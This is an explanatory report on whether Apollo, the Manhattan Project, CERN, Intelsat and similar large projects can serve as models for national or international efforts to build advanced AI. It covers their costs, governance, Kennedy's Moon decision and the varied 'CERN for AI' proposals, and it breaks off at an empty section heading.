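# Apollo, CERN and other large scientific projects as models for international cooperation on advanced AI

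## The projects, and what people hope to borrow from them

Many proposals for international cooperation on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are modelled on earlier large scientific or engineering projects. These include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; Apollo, which landed people on the Moon; the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA; and the International Space Station. Other models are CERN, a European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; Intelsat, an international organisation that set up a worldwide system of communications satellites; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France; and Apollo-Soyuz, a 1975 mission in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

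The technology at issue is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs needed to develop such models: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, uses the most compute in development, and at the frontier it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, so a government can count, buy or withhold them. That makes compute important both to plans for building AI together and to plans for limiting it.

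Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading AI models. Several proposals look beyond present models to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The paper argues that Intelsat, a satellite venture, should be taken seriously as a precedent.

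### Eight projects, national and joint

Apollo was a crash programme, a government effort to reach one technical goal by a deadline, with money and control concentrated. The United States ran it to compete with the Soviet Union. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* quotes President Kennedy asking, in April 1961, whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets". A joint project, by contrast, is one that several states pay for and govern together in order to build or discover something. Apollo is therefore a model of mobilisation and not, on its face, of cooperation. People who call for an international Apollo for AI can borrow its scale, but they need to look elsewhere for a way to govern the project.

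| Project | Dates | National or joint | Who paid | Rough cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | National, with British and Canadian participation | United States | $2.2 billion | First atomic bombs, 1945 |
| CERN | 1954 to now | Joint | 12 founding states; 25 members now | CHF 1.23 billion a year from members (2026) | Working laboratory; discovery of the Higgs boson, 2012 |
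| Apollo | 1960–73 | National | United States | $25.8 billion | Six Moon landings, 1969–72 |
| Intelsat | 1964–2001, then private | Joint, under American leadership | Members, by quota | $200 million (1964 estimate for the first system) | Global satellite coverage, 1969 |
| Apollo-Soyuz | 1972–75 | Joint, between rivals | United States and Soviet Union, each for its own side | $250 million on the American side | American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, July 1975 |
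| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | Joint, with loose coordination | United States most; also funders in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China | $3 billion | Goals met two years early |
| International Space Station | 1998 to now | Joint | United States, Russia, Europe, Japan, Canada | $150 billion (2025 dollars) | Crews aboard since 2000 |
| ITER | 2006 to now | Joint | European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, United States | Over €20 billion | Still under construction |

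The costs in the table are approximate, and they are not adjusted for inflation unless a year is given. The Manhattan Project figure is an estimate given in the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which puts Apollo at $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's figure for Apollo is higher, at $25.8 billion (about $309 billion in 2025 dollars), mainly because it also counts ground facilities, salaries and overhead.

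The cost of joint projects is even harder to establish, because each partner keeps its own accounts. *The Big Picture*, by NHGRI, the American institute that led the genome project, reports that precise accounting across the international funders was difficult, but that most people accept $3 billion as close. The Apollo-Soyuz figure comes from Apollo Explorer's copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's official history, and excludes Soviet spending. The space station's total comes from *Top 10 Most Expensive Space Missions Ever*, on the popular website Space Odyssey Hub, and is reliable only to an order of magnitude. ITER has no single agreed total, because its members supply much of the machine as finished parts.

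### Three things a model can offer

People who cite these projects as models want at least three different things from them: a way to mobilise effort, a way to share cost, knowledge and control, and a way to restrain competitors. No project in the table offers all three.

The two American crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, offer a model of national mobilisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, each took 0.4% of the country's GDP in its most expensive year, and Apollo took 2.2% of all federal spending in its peak year. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly a fifteenth of what it had cost by 1946, and congressional leaders kept funding it without knowing what they were paying for. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes about 4% of spending to the end of 1945 to the bomb laboratory at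 Los Alamos, and more than 80% to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material. A government that mobilised in this way for AI would likewise spend most of the money on physical infrastructure and its operation, including chips, data centres and electricity, but neither programme would teach it how to share the result with other governments.

CERN and Intelsat are the precedents for sharing, and they work on different principles. CERN's members pay towards its capital and running costs on a common scale and sit on a council that takes the important decisions. CERN's 2026 figures put Germany's share at 20.4% and Estonia's at under 0.2%. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each Intelsat participant a quota that set how much it paid, how much of the satellites it owned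 and how many votes it cast. This is weighted voting, in which members' votes differ in size, for example by use or by money paid in. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but on the most important matters it needed a further 12.5% from others.

The genome project shared knowledge more than control. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) counts 20 universities and research centres in six countries among those that did the sequencing. On the space station and at ITER, each partner builds its share of the hardware.

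International projects have rarely mobilised resources on the scale of the largest national ones. Intelsat's founders expected to spend $200 million on their first system, less than Apollo cost in an average month of 1966. Apollo-Soyuz was cheap partly because the American spacecraft was left over from the Moon programme. The International Space Station is the main exception among finished projects, and ITER may become another.

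Restraint is the hardest feature to find among the projects in the table. CERN does not stop anyone from building an accelerator, and Apollo-Soyuz did not limit what else either side could launch. Intelsat comes nearest, because its founders committed to a single global commercial system and at first did not allow members to set up regional ones. Forethought credits it with a near-monopoly of international communications satellites for more than a decade. But its rules bound only members. In 1971 the Soviet Union, which had not joined, launched Intersputnik, a competing system that stayed small.

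Writers on AI governance make the same distinction between building and restraining. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put research, development and the spread of technology in one group of functions and rulemaking and enforcement in another. They cite CERN and ITER as precedents for a joint effort on AI safety research, and organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents for a body that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI megaproject (a single project costing a billion dollars or more) among the ways to steer compute towards good uses. They put caps on computing clusters and shared control over risky training runs under a separate heading, enforcement.

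A restraint agreement, in which states promise not to do something, needs verification, a way for the parties to check that others keep their word. A laboratory or a satellite network does not provide this by itself. But Ho and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that a share in jointly built AI could give states a reason to accept limits they would otherwise refuse.

### Two limits of arguing from famous projects

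Nobody proposes the Synthetic Fuels Corporation as a model for AI. The United States created it in response to the oil crises of the 1970s, and it closed in 1986 after energy prices had fallen and the government had lost interest. It was part of a much larger federal effort in energy research, which at its height, from 1975 to 1980, spent about $7 billion a year in 2008 prices, the same yearly average that the Congressional Research Service gives for Apollo. Over 35 years the energy programmes cost more than Apollo, but observers generally regard them as less successful. People leave them out of these discussions for that reason, so a list of models drawn from memory will make large projects look more reliable than they are.

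People also select within success stories, often citing the most spectacular result. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that people who want to repeat the American scientific effort of the Second World War often invoke the Manhattan Project and overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that started and managed the broader effort. Atomic fission was one of its dozens of programmes. But people also cite ITER as a precedent, although it has yet to produce what its members are paying for.

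The second limit is that a handful of cases cannot isolate a cause, which would be true even if everyone remembered the failures. The Congressional Research Service records several differences between Apollo, which reached its goal, and the energy programmes, which fell short. Apollo had one clear objective, while the energy programmes had several that conflicted. Apollo's customer was the government, whereas the new energy technologies had to attract private buyers. Apollo was driven by a military and political rivalry, and the energy work by an economic problem. Apollo also took about four times the share of GDP in its peak year. Any of these differences might have been decisive, and three programmes (the third is the Manhattan Project) are too few to separate their effects.

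*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found acknowledgement across these works that history can't be rerun with one thing changed, that the case of interest is often the only one of its kind, and that the surviving record may be biased. Hatz still defends such comparisons because they can supply concepts, warn of what will not work, and make it possible to discuss ambitious schemes. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

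This defence is sound for the uses it names, but it gives less support to a proposal that copies an institution and expects a similar result. A single case can show that something is possible, which is all Forethought means in calling Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multilateral project in a commercially and strategically important technology. One success is almost no evidence of how often such ventures would succeed. The details of a case are often better evidence than its outcome, because we can trace how a voting rule or a payment scheme worked, step by step, and then ask whether the conditions that made it work would hold for AI.

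### Five positions and four questions

Five main views have formed on what to copy.

- One country should run a national crash programme, on the pattern of Apollo or the Manhattan Project, to reach the most advanced AI before its rivals.
- States should pay for a shared public laboratory, often under the name "CERN for AI", a label that covers several quite different proposals.
- A leading country, in practice the United States, should build advanced AI with its allies in a venture like Intelsat, keeping the largest vote and giving the others a real one.
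- The world should have a single international developer, a joint body that alone would be allowed to build AI above a set level of capability.
- States should put restraint first, agreeing on what none of them will build and checking that the others comply, instead of building anything together.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a structure based largely on Intelsat's. The proposal falls between the allied venture and the single developer, because most of its expected benefit comes from the project having a monopoly on AGI, in law or in fact.

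The five camps disagree on four questions. Does AI offer a large project an achievable goal, like landing on the Moon? Does sharing a project among states make it cheaper and faster, or more expensive and slower? On what terms could governments bring in the private companies that now build the leading models? And can rival powers, above all the United States and China, share such a project?

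## The case for a national crash programme like Apollo

People who want one country to build the most advanced AI alone, before its rivals, usually cite Apollo or the Manhattan Project. They argue that a government can reach a very hard technical goal within a few years if it names the goal, funds it fully and puts one organisation in charge. This claim is easier to check against Apollo, because NASA ran the programme in public and historians have studied its records in detail.

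### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

NASA wanted to send people to the Moon before any president supported the idea. Its planners chose a landing as their long-range goal for human spaceflight in 1959 and named the project Apollo the following year, but President Eisenhower would not pay for it. Logsdon's *Project Apollo* recounts that a committee of scientific advisers put the cost at $8 billion for Apollo itself and a further $26 billion to $38 billion for a landing. Eisenhower replied that he "was not about to hock his jewels" when somebody compared the plan to Queen Isabella's backing of Columbus.

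Kennedy was not much keener at first. In March 1961, two months after taking office, he gave NASA more money for rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft. Then, on 12 April, the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, into orbit. Two days later Kennedy asked his advisers how to catch up. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, thought it might take a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion.

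On 17 April American-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, but failed within three days. It is hard to know how much this influenced Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon. Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, found that nobody explicitly linked the two at any of the meetings on space. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told Logsdon he was sure the failure had had an effect.

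On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The Soviet Union led because it had more powerful rockets, but Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's rocket team, told Johnson that a Moon landing would need a rocket with about ten times the performance of any the Soviets had. The United States had no such rocket and the Soviets probably didn't either, so the two would start almost level. NASA's engineers had also concluded in February that a landing required no invention or breakthrough, and estimated its cost at $7 billion. It eventually cost about $26 billion, which was more than they had estimated but less than the figure that had deterred Eisenhower.

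James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended a moon landing before the end of the decade. They justified it on grounds of national prestige, as part of "the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". Kennedy's budget director and one of his economic advisers told him the same money would do more good elsewhere. He went ahead anyway and announced the goal to Congress on 25 May 1961, six weeks after Gagarin's flight. Congress approved the first funds with little opposition, and NASA's budget for the next year rose by 89%.

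In a private meeting taped in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb "I'm not that interested in space" and said that only the hope of beating the Soviets could justify spending so much so fast. He had looked for a contest the United States could win, and a Moon landing was the best one available.

### How NASA ran the programme

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9% to 4.4% of federal spending. Apollo accounted for about half of the peak budget. Most of the money went to companies. NASA's staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 to 376,700. By the end of 1961, NASA had hired Boeing, North American and Douglas to build the three stages of the Moon rocket, and North American to build the spacecraft as well.

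Even so, when Brainerd Holmes, who ran the human spaceflight office, wanted another $400 million in 1962 to speed up Apollo, Webb refused. He wanted Congress to trust his budgets and would not take the money from other programmes. He told Kennedy that the existing target, a landing in late 1967, was demanding but did not amount to a crash programme, whereas a landing in 1966 would take "a crash, high-risk effort". Kennedy kept to Webb's schedule.

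When Kennedy made his speech, NASA had not decided how to get to the Moon. It was considering sending a single huge rocket straight to the surface or assembling the spacecraft in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, bypassed his managers to argue for a third option, called lunar orbit rendezvous. The main ship would stay in lunar orbit while a small lander went down and came back. Since the fuel and equipment for the journey home never had to land, the mission weighed much less, and one Saturn V rocket could launch it. NASA's two main centres studied the options for months before they agreed with Houbolt. Wiesner still thought the choice was a serious mistake and took the dispute to Kennedy, who let Webb decide. In November 1962, after engineers had spent more than a million hours on the studies, NASA announced that the choice was final.

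NASA then had to make the work of hundreds of companies fit together. It relied on systems management, which combined methods for central design control, documentation and testing, many of them from the military missile programmes. NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999) explains that the agency centralised authority over everything from design and procurement to spare parts and training. Owen Morris, who managed the lunar lander, recalled that the biggest challenge was communication, because engineers used to small projects where everyone knew each other suddenly had tens of thousands of colleagues. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *Communications of the ACM* that planners worked backwards from the launch date to find when each of thousands of subsystems had to be ready for testing, and then when it had to be designed and ordered.

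By 1963 the programme was in trouble. George Mueller, who had worked on the Minuteman nuclear missile, replaced Holmes in September and asked two experienced engineers for a private assessment. They told him that NASA probably could not land anyone within the decade at an acceptable risk, and that the first attempt was likely in late 1971. About a month later Mueller introduced "all-up" testing. Von Braun's team had always proved one part of a rocket before adding the next, but Mueller ordered them to fly the first Saturn V with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top. This would save much time if it worked, but a failure could destroy the whole vehicle and leave engineers unsure of the cause. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, and von Braun later agreed that a landing as early as 1969 would have been impossible without all-up testing.

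The hurry also killed three astronauts, when a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a ground test in January 1967. Lambright reports in *Managing America to the Moon* that a contractor had warned of the fire danger and nobody acted. A NASA manager had also sharply criticised North American's work in 1965, but others softened the message as they passed it up, and Webb did not learn of the report until after the fire. NASA flew no crews for 20 months. "We were too gung-ho about the schedule", the mission controller Gene Kranz told his team afterwards, adding that they had shut out problems they saw every day. Anyone who proposes an AI programme with a fixed deadline should take seriously the risk that the pressure that got Apollo to the Moon on time also made people less willing to report faults.

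### The coalition behind it

Lambright argues that the national consensus created by Kennedy's speech lasted a year or two at most, and he rejects the common view that it explains Apollo. In his account, it lasted long enough for NASA to sign the main contracts and hire its managers, and Webb spent the rest of the decade building and repairing a coalition to keep the money coming.

Some of this was ordinary politics. NASA inspected 23 sites for its new centre for human spaceflight and chose Houston, the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget. Webb also set up a programme of university grants, including many doctoral fellowships, partly to win over scientists who complained that NASA was taking their colleagues. In 1963 the editor of *Science* polled scientists with no ties to NASA, and they opposed the Moon programme by 110 to 3. When Johnson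 became president and wanted to concentrate on social reform, Webb presented the space programme as a way to develop poorer regions and improve education.

Webb also used the coalition to protect his engineers. Politicians mostly left technical decisions to NASA in return for contracts in their states and support for their causes. The arrangement nearly broke down after the fire, when Congress investigated how North American had won its contract, but enough of Webb's allies stood by him for it to survive.

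Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped hold this coalition together, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to start a national AI programme and open it to other countries later. Politicians who vote for a programme to beat a rival may lose interest once the rival becomes a partner. When Kennedy suggested in 1963 that the two powers might cooperate in space, critics in Congress used the suggestion to attack NASA's budget, and NASA got a much smaller increase than it had asked for.

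### What Apollo left behind

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. Five more crews had landed by the end of 1972, bringing the number of astronauts who had walked there to twelve. The programme demonstrated American power, as Kennedy had wanted. Half a century later, Logsdon judged it a remarkable foreign policy success whose prestige has lasted.

Apollo did not last as a space programme. NASA's budget began to fall in 1966, three years before the first landing, and by the 1970s the agency had about a third of its former buying power. NASA had planned nine more landings after Apollo 11. It cancelled one in January 1970 and proposed cancelling two more that September, after an explosion nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston centre, had wanted to stop soon after the first landing, "before we lose someone". Logsdon traces part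 of the problem to the deadline. Engineers designed everything to get astronauts to the Moon as early as possible, so the Saturn V was too expensive to keep flying and the lander was useless for anything else. In 1972 the United States more or less started again with the space shuttle.

Supporters of large public projects often claim that Apollo paid for itself through new technology and economic growth. This is hard to measure because NASA chose contractors that were already good at the relevant work and might have grown without its money. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had the relevant skills. They compared these local industries with others before and after the space race began, using data on large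 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. If NASA's money caused growth, the industries with the right skills should have pulled ahead only after the race began.

In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study, Kantor said that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50% relative to the rest. But these industries did not become more productive, and the benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Larger gains did not appear later either, as they should have if firms had needed time to learn to use the new technology.

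The estimate of output per dollar spent fell from $1.60 in the 2023 working paper, about the same as for ordinary government spending, to only $0.30 in the 2025 interview with Whalley. *Moonshot*, the published version of the study (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), calls the economic effects "only modest". With a revision that large, neither figure deserves much weight, but both versions found little sign of wider technological benefits. The study covers manufacturing and leaves out what NASA spent at universities and in its own laboratories. Some benefits would also be hard to find by comparing counties. Haigh notes that each Apollo guidance computer used about 5,000 simple microchips, and that this demand helped bring the price of a chip down from around $1,000 to $20, which would have benefited buyers everywhere.

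Kantor's explanation is that Apollo "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development, without adding much basic knowledge. Whalley concludes that people should judge such a mission by how much they value completing it. That standard helps the case for an AI programme, because AGI would have enormous economic use, whereas a Moon landing had almost none. The programme's supporters therefore do not need spin-offs to justify the cost, but they cannot cite Apollo as proof that a national programme makes the economy around it more productive.

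### The Manhattan Project compared

The Manhattan Project was faster than Apollo and cost less than a tenth as much in the dollars of the day. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb about three years later, in July 1945, whereas Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing. Nobody knew at the start which method of making the explosive material would work, so General Leslie Groves, the officer in command, built plants for several methods at once. This was wasteful by normal standards, but it ensured that one failure could not stop the project. Groves also kept the project secret. Most workers did not know what they were making, and Britain took part only as a junior partner. Groves never had to win over voters, universities and congressional committees as Webb did, because the country was at war and the public did not know the project existed.

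### The proposals for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race in AI "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison is attractive if AGI would give a decisive advantage to the first country that has it, because being second could then be disastrous. A government that believes this has good reason to concentrate its money and talent and to keep the results from its rivals.

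In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, also want a large national effort but think the commission chose the wrong precedent. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon", so the country that applies it most widely will gain most. A secret military project would be bad at spreading it, because people do not adopt technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but is still associated with the bomb.

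They also doubt that the United States would win the race that a Manhattan-style project would intensify. Current AI methods need huge investments in data centres and electricity, and China is very good at building infrastructure. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and by their figures was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. They think China can use older chips and more efficient methods to partly make up for the advantage in compute that the United States gets from its limits on chip exports.

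Apollo appeals to them because it was civilian and public, and because it involved schools, universities and companies. Their version for AI would pay for education and for help to small businesses, much as agricultural advisers help farmers. It would support research on safety, security and alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. It would also collect data on how experts solve real problems, expand energy production, especially nuclear power, and pursue diplomacy with China to keep competition from becoming dangerous. They point out that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of GDP, which would now be about $100 billion a year, but that was the share in each programme's most expensive year. They also thought that training a single leading model might cost at least $100 billion by 2027, so a programme with that budget could not outspend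 the AI companies by much and still pay for everything else on the list.

Their account of Apollo is selective. They are right about education, since Webb's grants did train scientists and engineers. But they want a peaceful scientific effort that would calm the rivalry with China, whereas Kennedy paid for Apollo to win a race. They also credit Apollo with spreading technology through society, though Kantor and Whalley found little spread beyond the contractors. Their programme has many aims and no deadline, which makes it look more like the federal energy programmes of the 1970s than like Apollo. Each item on their list may be worth paying for, but we can learn little from Apollo's record about whether the whole programme would succeed.

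### What the United States has set up

The government's actual programme is much smaller than either model. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories and to train AI models on them for scientific research. It compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI before anyone else. Any new money would also have to come from Congress, because an executive order cannot provide it.

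In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. A task force may improve coordination between agencies, but it falls far short of Apollo under Webb, who had a single goal with a deadline, thousands of engineers on his own staff and the authority to settle technical disputes. The leading American models still come from private companies, which set their own goals and schedules.

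### Objections to both models

Haigh thinks people who call for "moonshots" have forgotten what Apollo was. It did something extremely expensive and difficult a few times, with no direct economic return and no attempt to make it cheap or routine. It also depended on avoiding scientific surprises. Nobody can schedule a fundamental breakthrough, so NASA spent money pushing known technologies further, and where two methods would work it chose the better-proven and more expensive one. Whether AGI can be approached this way depends on how much is still to be discovered. Feasibility is also the first of four conditions Logsdon set in 1970 for repeating a decision like Kennedy's.

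Haigh offers ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, as an alternative model. Like Apollo, it was a Cold War government project, and its first four sites went live a few months after Apollo 11. By the time Apollo ended, ARPANET had received less than a thousandth as much money. It had no grand final goal, and its builders got something working, found that people used it mainly for email, and developed it from there. When Haigh wrote, about half the world's population was online, whereas nobody had been to the Moon since 1972. The comparison is a little unfair, since Haigh picked the most successful small project of the period, just as others pick the most successful large one. Still, it counts against the assumption that an important technology needs a programme on Apollo's scale.

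Other critics object to treating AI as a space race. They say this encourages governments to see progress elsewhere as a loss, puts pressure on them to regulate less, and favours advanced technology over social problems. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* adds that the space race mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace, whereas people expect AI to affect every part of the economy. That makes it harder to define winning. Armstrong's first step publicly settled the race to the Moon, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A country that reached AGI first would still have to put it to use and keep its lead.

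Gibbons criticises the nuclear comparison. She accepts that it usefully draws attention to how much power single individuals hold: an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, an AI model may cause harm later, through any of the people who use it. There is no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that its users can keep improving. Gibbons wants the American government to have more time to deal with these threats. A programme "dedicated to racing" would work against that, although it might move some decisions about release from company executives to elected officials, which would answer part of her concern.

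In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, calls talk of an AI arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She would rather policymakers looked to the space race, in which diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. The rivals did agree on rules, above all in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. But they negotiated it while NASA was still racing to get there first, and Apollo itself did not require the United States to share anything.

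## The case for a shared public laboratory like CERN

CERN, which 25 governments now support, has run for more than seventy years, while Apollo depended on one government that did not sustain its funding. People who want states to share AI research often cite CERN's record. Most of them want a publicly funded laboratory that works for public purposes alongside the AI companies, which would be free to continue their own work.

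### How governments founded CERN

In the late 1940s many European physicists were leaving for the United States, which had better laboratories and more money. No European country could afford to compete alone. CERN's official history credits a handful of physicists with solving this problem, beginning with Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate who proposed a "multi-national laboratory" to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949.

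In a blog post on the founding, Seifert finds this account too diplomatic. A French official read out de Broglie's message, and de Broglie did little for the laboratory afterwards. Seifert thinks Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome, did most of the work. Amaldi turned down a post Fermi offered him in Chicago in 1946 because he disliked the military secrecy there. His group in Italy then worked out what an accelerator would cost, and he spent the next few years arguing that European countries should share one.

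The plan made little progress until Americans took it up. Amaldi's colleague Gilberto Bernardini moved to the United States and described it to Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate who had helped build up the Brookhaven laboratory. In Seifert's telling, Rabi saw a chance to strengthen Western Europe in a way that also served the United States. French and Nordic plans for a joint laboratory both left out West Germany, which the Americans wanted to include. The Americans were also uneasy about French interest in nuclear weapons, and a laboratory with accelerators but no reactors would advance physics without helping anyone build a bomb. Rabi persuaded American diplomats to sponsor a resolution asking UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, to help set up regional research laboratories. He presented it in Florence in June 1950.

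Amaldi then toured Europe with Pierre Auger, the French physicist who ran UNESCO's science division, to win over governments. The British asked whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Niels Bohr, who had his own plans for Copenhagen, doubted that such a large project was feasible, although other accounts name him among the laboratory's early champions. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in early 1952 and soon chose Geneva as the site. Twelve states signed the full convention at a meeting in Paris that began on 29 June 1953, according to Årrestad in *CERN 70*. By 29 September 1954, nearly five years after the Lausanne conference, enough of them had ratified it for CERN to exist legally.

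Seifert calls the post "a patchwork of inferences" drawn from about 20 hours of research, so its account of American motives is uncertain. The order of events is more certain. Physicists had wanted a shared accelerator for years, and governments acted once a powerful state wanted one too, for reasons largely unrelated to particle physics. Many scientists already support a CERN for AI, but its supporters still need to find governments with a motive as strong as the one the Americans had in 1950.

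### CERN's rules and record

CERN's members contribute in proportion to their national income, but Germany and Estonia have equal power on the council. According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, each member sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but casts a single vote, and a simple majority is normally enough. Intelsat, by contrast, tied votes to financial contributions. Equal votes are easier to accept at CERN, where the largest member pays a fifth of the total, than they would have been at Intelsat, which the United States dominated.

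The convention also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. The main machines are all at one site on the Swiss-French border. Scientists from the member states come to use them, often for a few years, and then go home.

In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026), a CERN representative explains that to join CERN, a country needs scientists who can contribute visibly to the research and an industry able to compete for contracts. CERN was designed for countries that already had something to contribute, which matters because some people hope a CERN for AI would help countries with little compute of their own.

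CERN has a very good scientific record. Its experiments found the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, and in 2012 the Higgs boson, almost half a century after theorists had proposed it. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator that made the Higgs discovery possible. The World Wide Web also began at CERN, as an unplanned by-product.

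Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European research confederation CAIRNE, list six features that CAIRNE considers the key to this success:

- A treaty between governments gives CERN legitimacy and financial stability.
- CERN takes only public money, and no company, single country or outside body such as the European Commission controls it.
- Its council combines scientific and political delegates.
- Its funding is large and, because the treaty binds members to pay, lasts for decades.
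- It concentrates people, money and equipment in one place.
- Researchers take what they learn back to their own countries.

A new administration would find it much harder to dismantle or repurpose a treaty organisation with two dozen members than a national agency. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) notes that the American government dismantled and repurposed its own AI Safety Institute within two years of creating it.

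The list as a whole is weaker evidence, because CAIRNE wants Europe to build such a laboratory and drew the list from a single success, CERN. ITER also has a treaty, public funding and one main site, but it is still under construction. These features therefore don't guarantee a good international laboratory, though they may well be necessary for one.

CERN also had an advantage that a new laboratory could not get by copying its rules. CERN's founders could promise to publish everything because they had left out reactors, the part of nuclear research that governments wanted to keep secret, and the remaining research had almost no military or commercial value. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and nobody has found a way to separate the harmless part so neatly. A laboratory that published how to build the most capable models would be releasing the kind of sensitive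 research that CERN excluded.

### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first suggesting a "CERN for AI" in public, in 2017. The label has since spread to schemes that have little in common. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes with a summary of the catalogue, which the essay's author drafted with an AI model. It gives four main meanings:

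- A public counterweight to the companies, which would provide academics with compute and other resources. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* belongs here: CLAIRE, as CAIRNE was then known, has asked since 2018 for AI infrastructure that the public owns and operates.
- An international institute for AI safety, which would study and test models that others build.
- A way to make Europe competitive, by giving it enough compute and talent to produce leading models of its own.
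- A joint project of several countries to build frontier AI.

Plans for serving academics vary widely, as do plans for a joint developer. For academics, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues propose a multilateral research institute in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. Switzerland's ICAIN is a network that already shares computing power, data and expertise between existing centres. Its backers say it works on principles similar to CERN's, according to Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI*, but it has no central laboratory. For a joint developer, Brundage imagines a civilian project that builds on the existing companies in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, while the Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a version that would move all frontier training into one facility.

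Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wonders whether to keep using the term "CERN for AI", because different designs could have very different results. His worry is justified, since a politician can endorse the idea without deciding whether the laboratory should build frontier models, test them or just rent out computers, and supporters of all three may think they have won. A computing centre for academics can follow CERN in publishing its results and admitting many countries, whereas a developer of frontier AI would have to keep secrets, choose its members carefully and spend far more.

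### The case for a laboratory beside the companies

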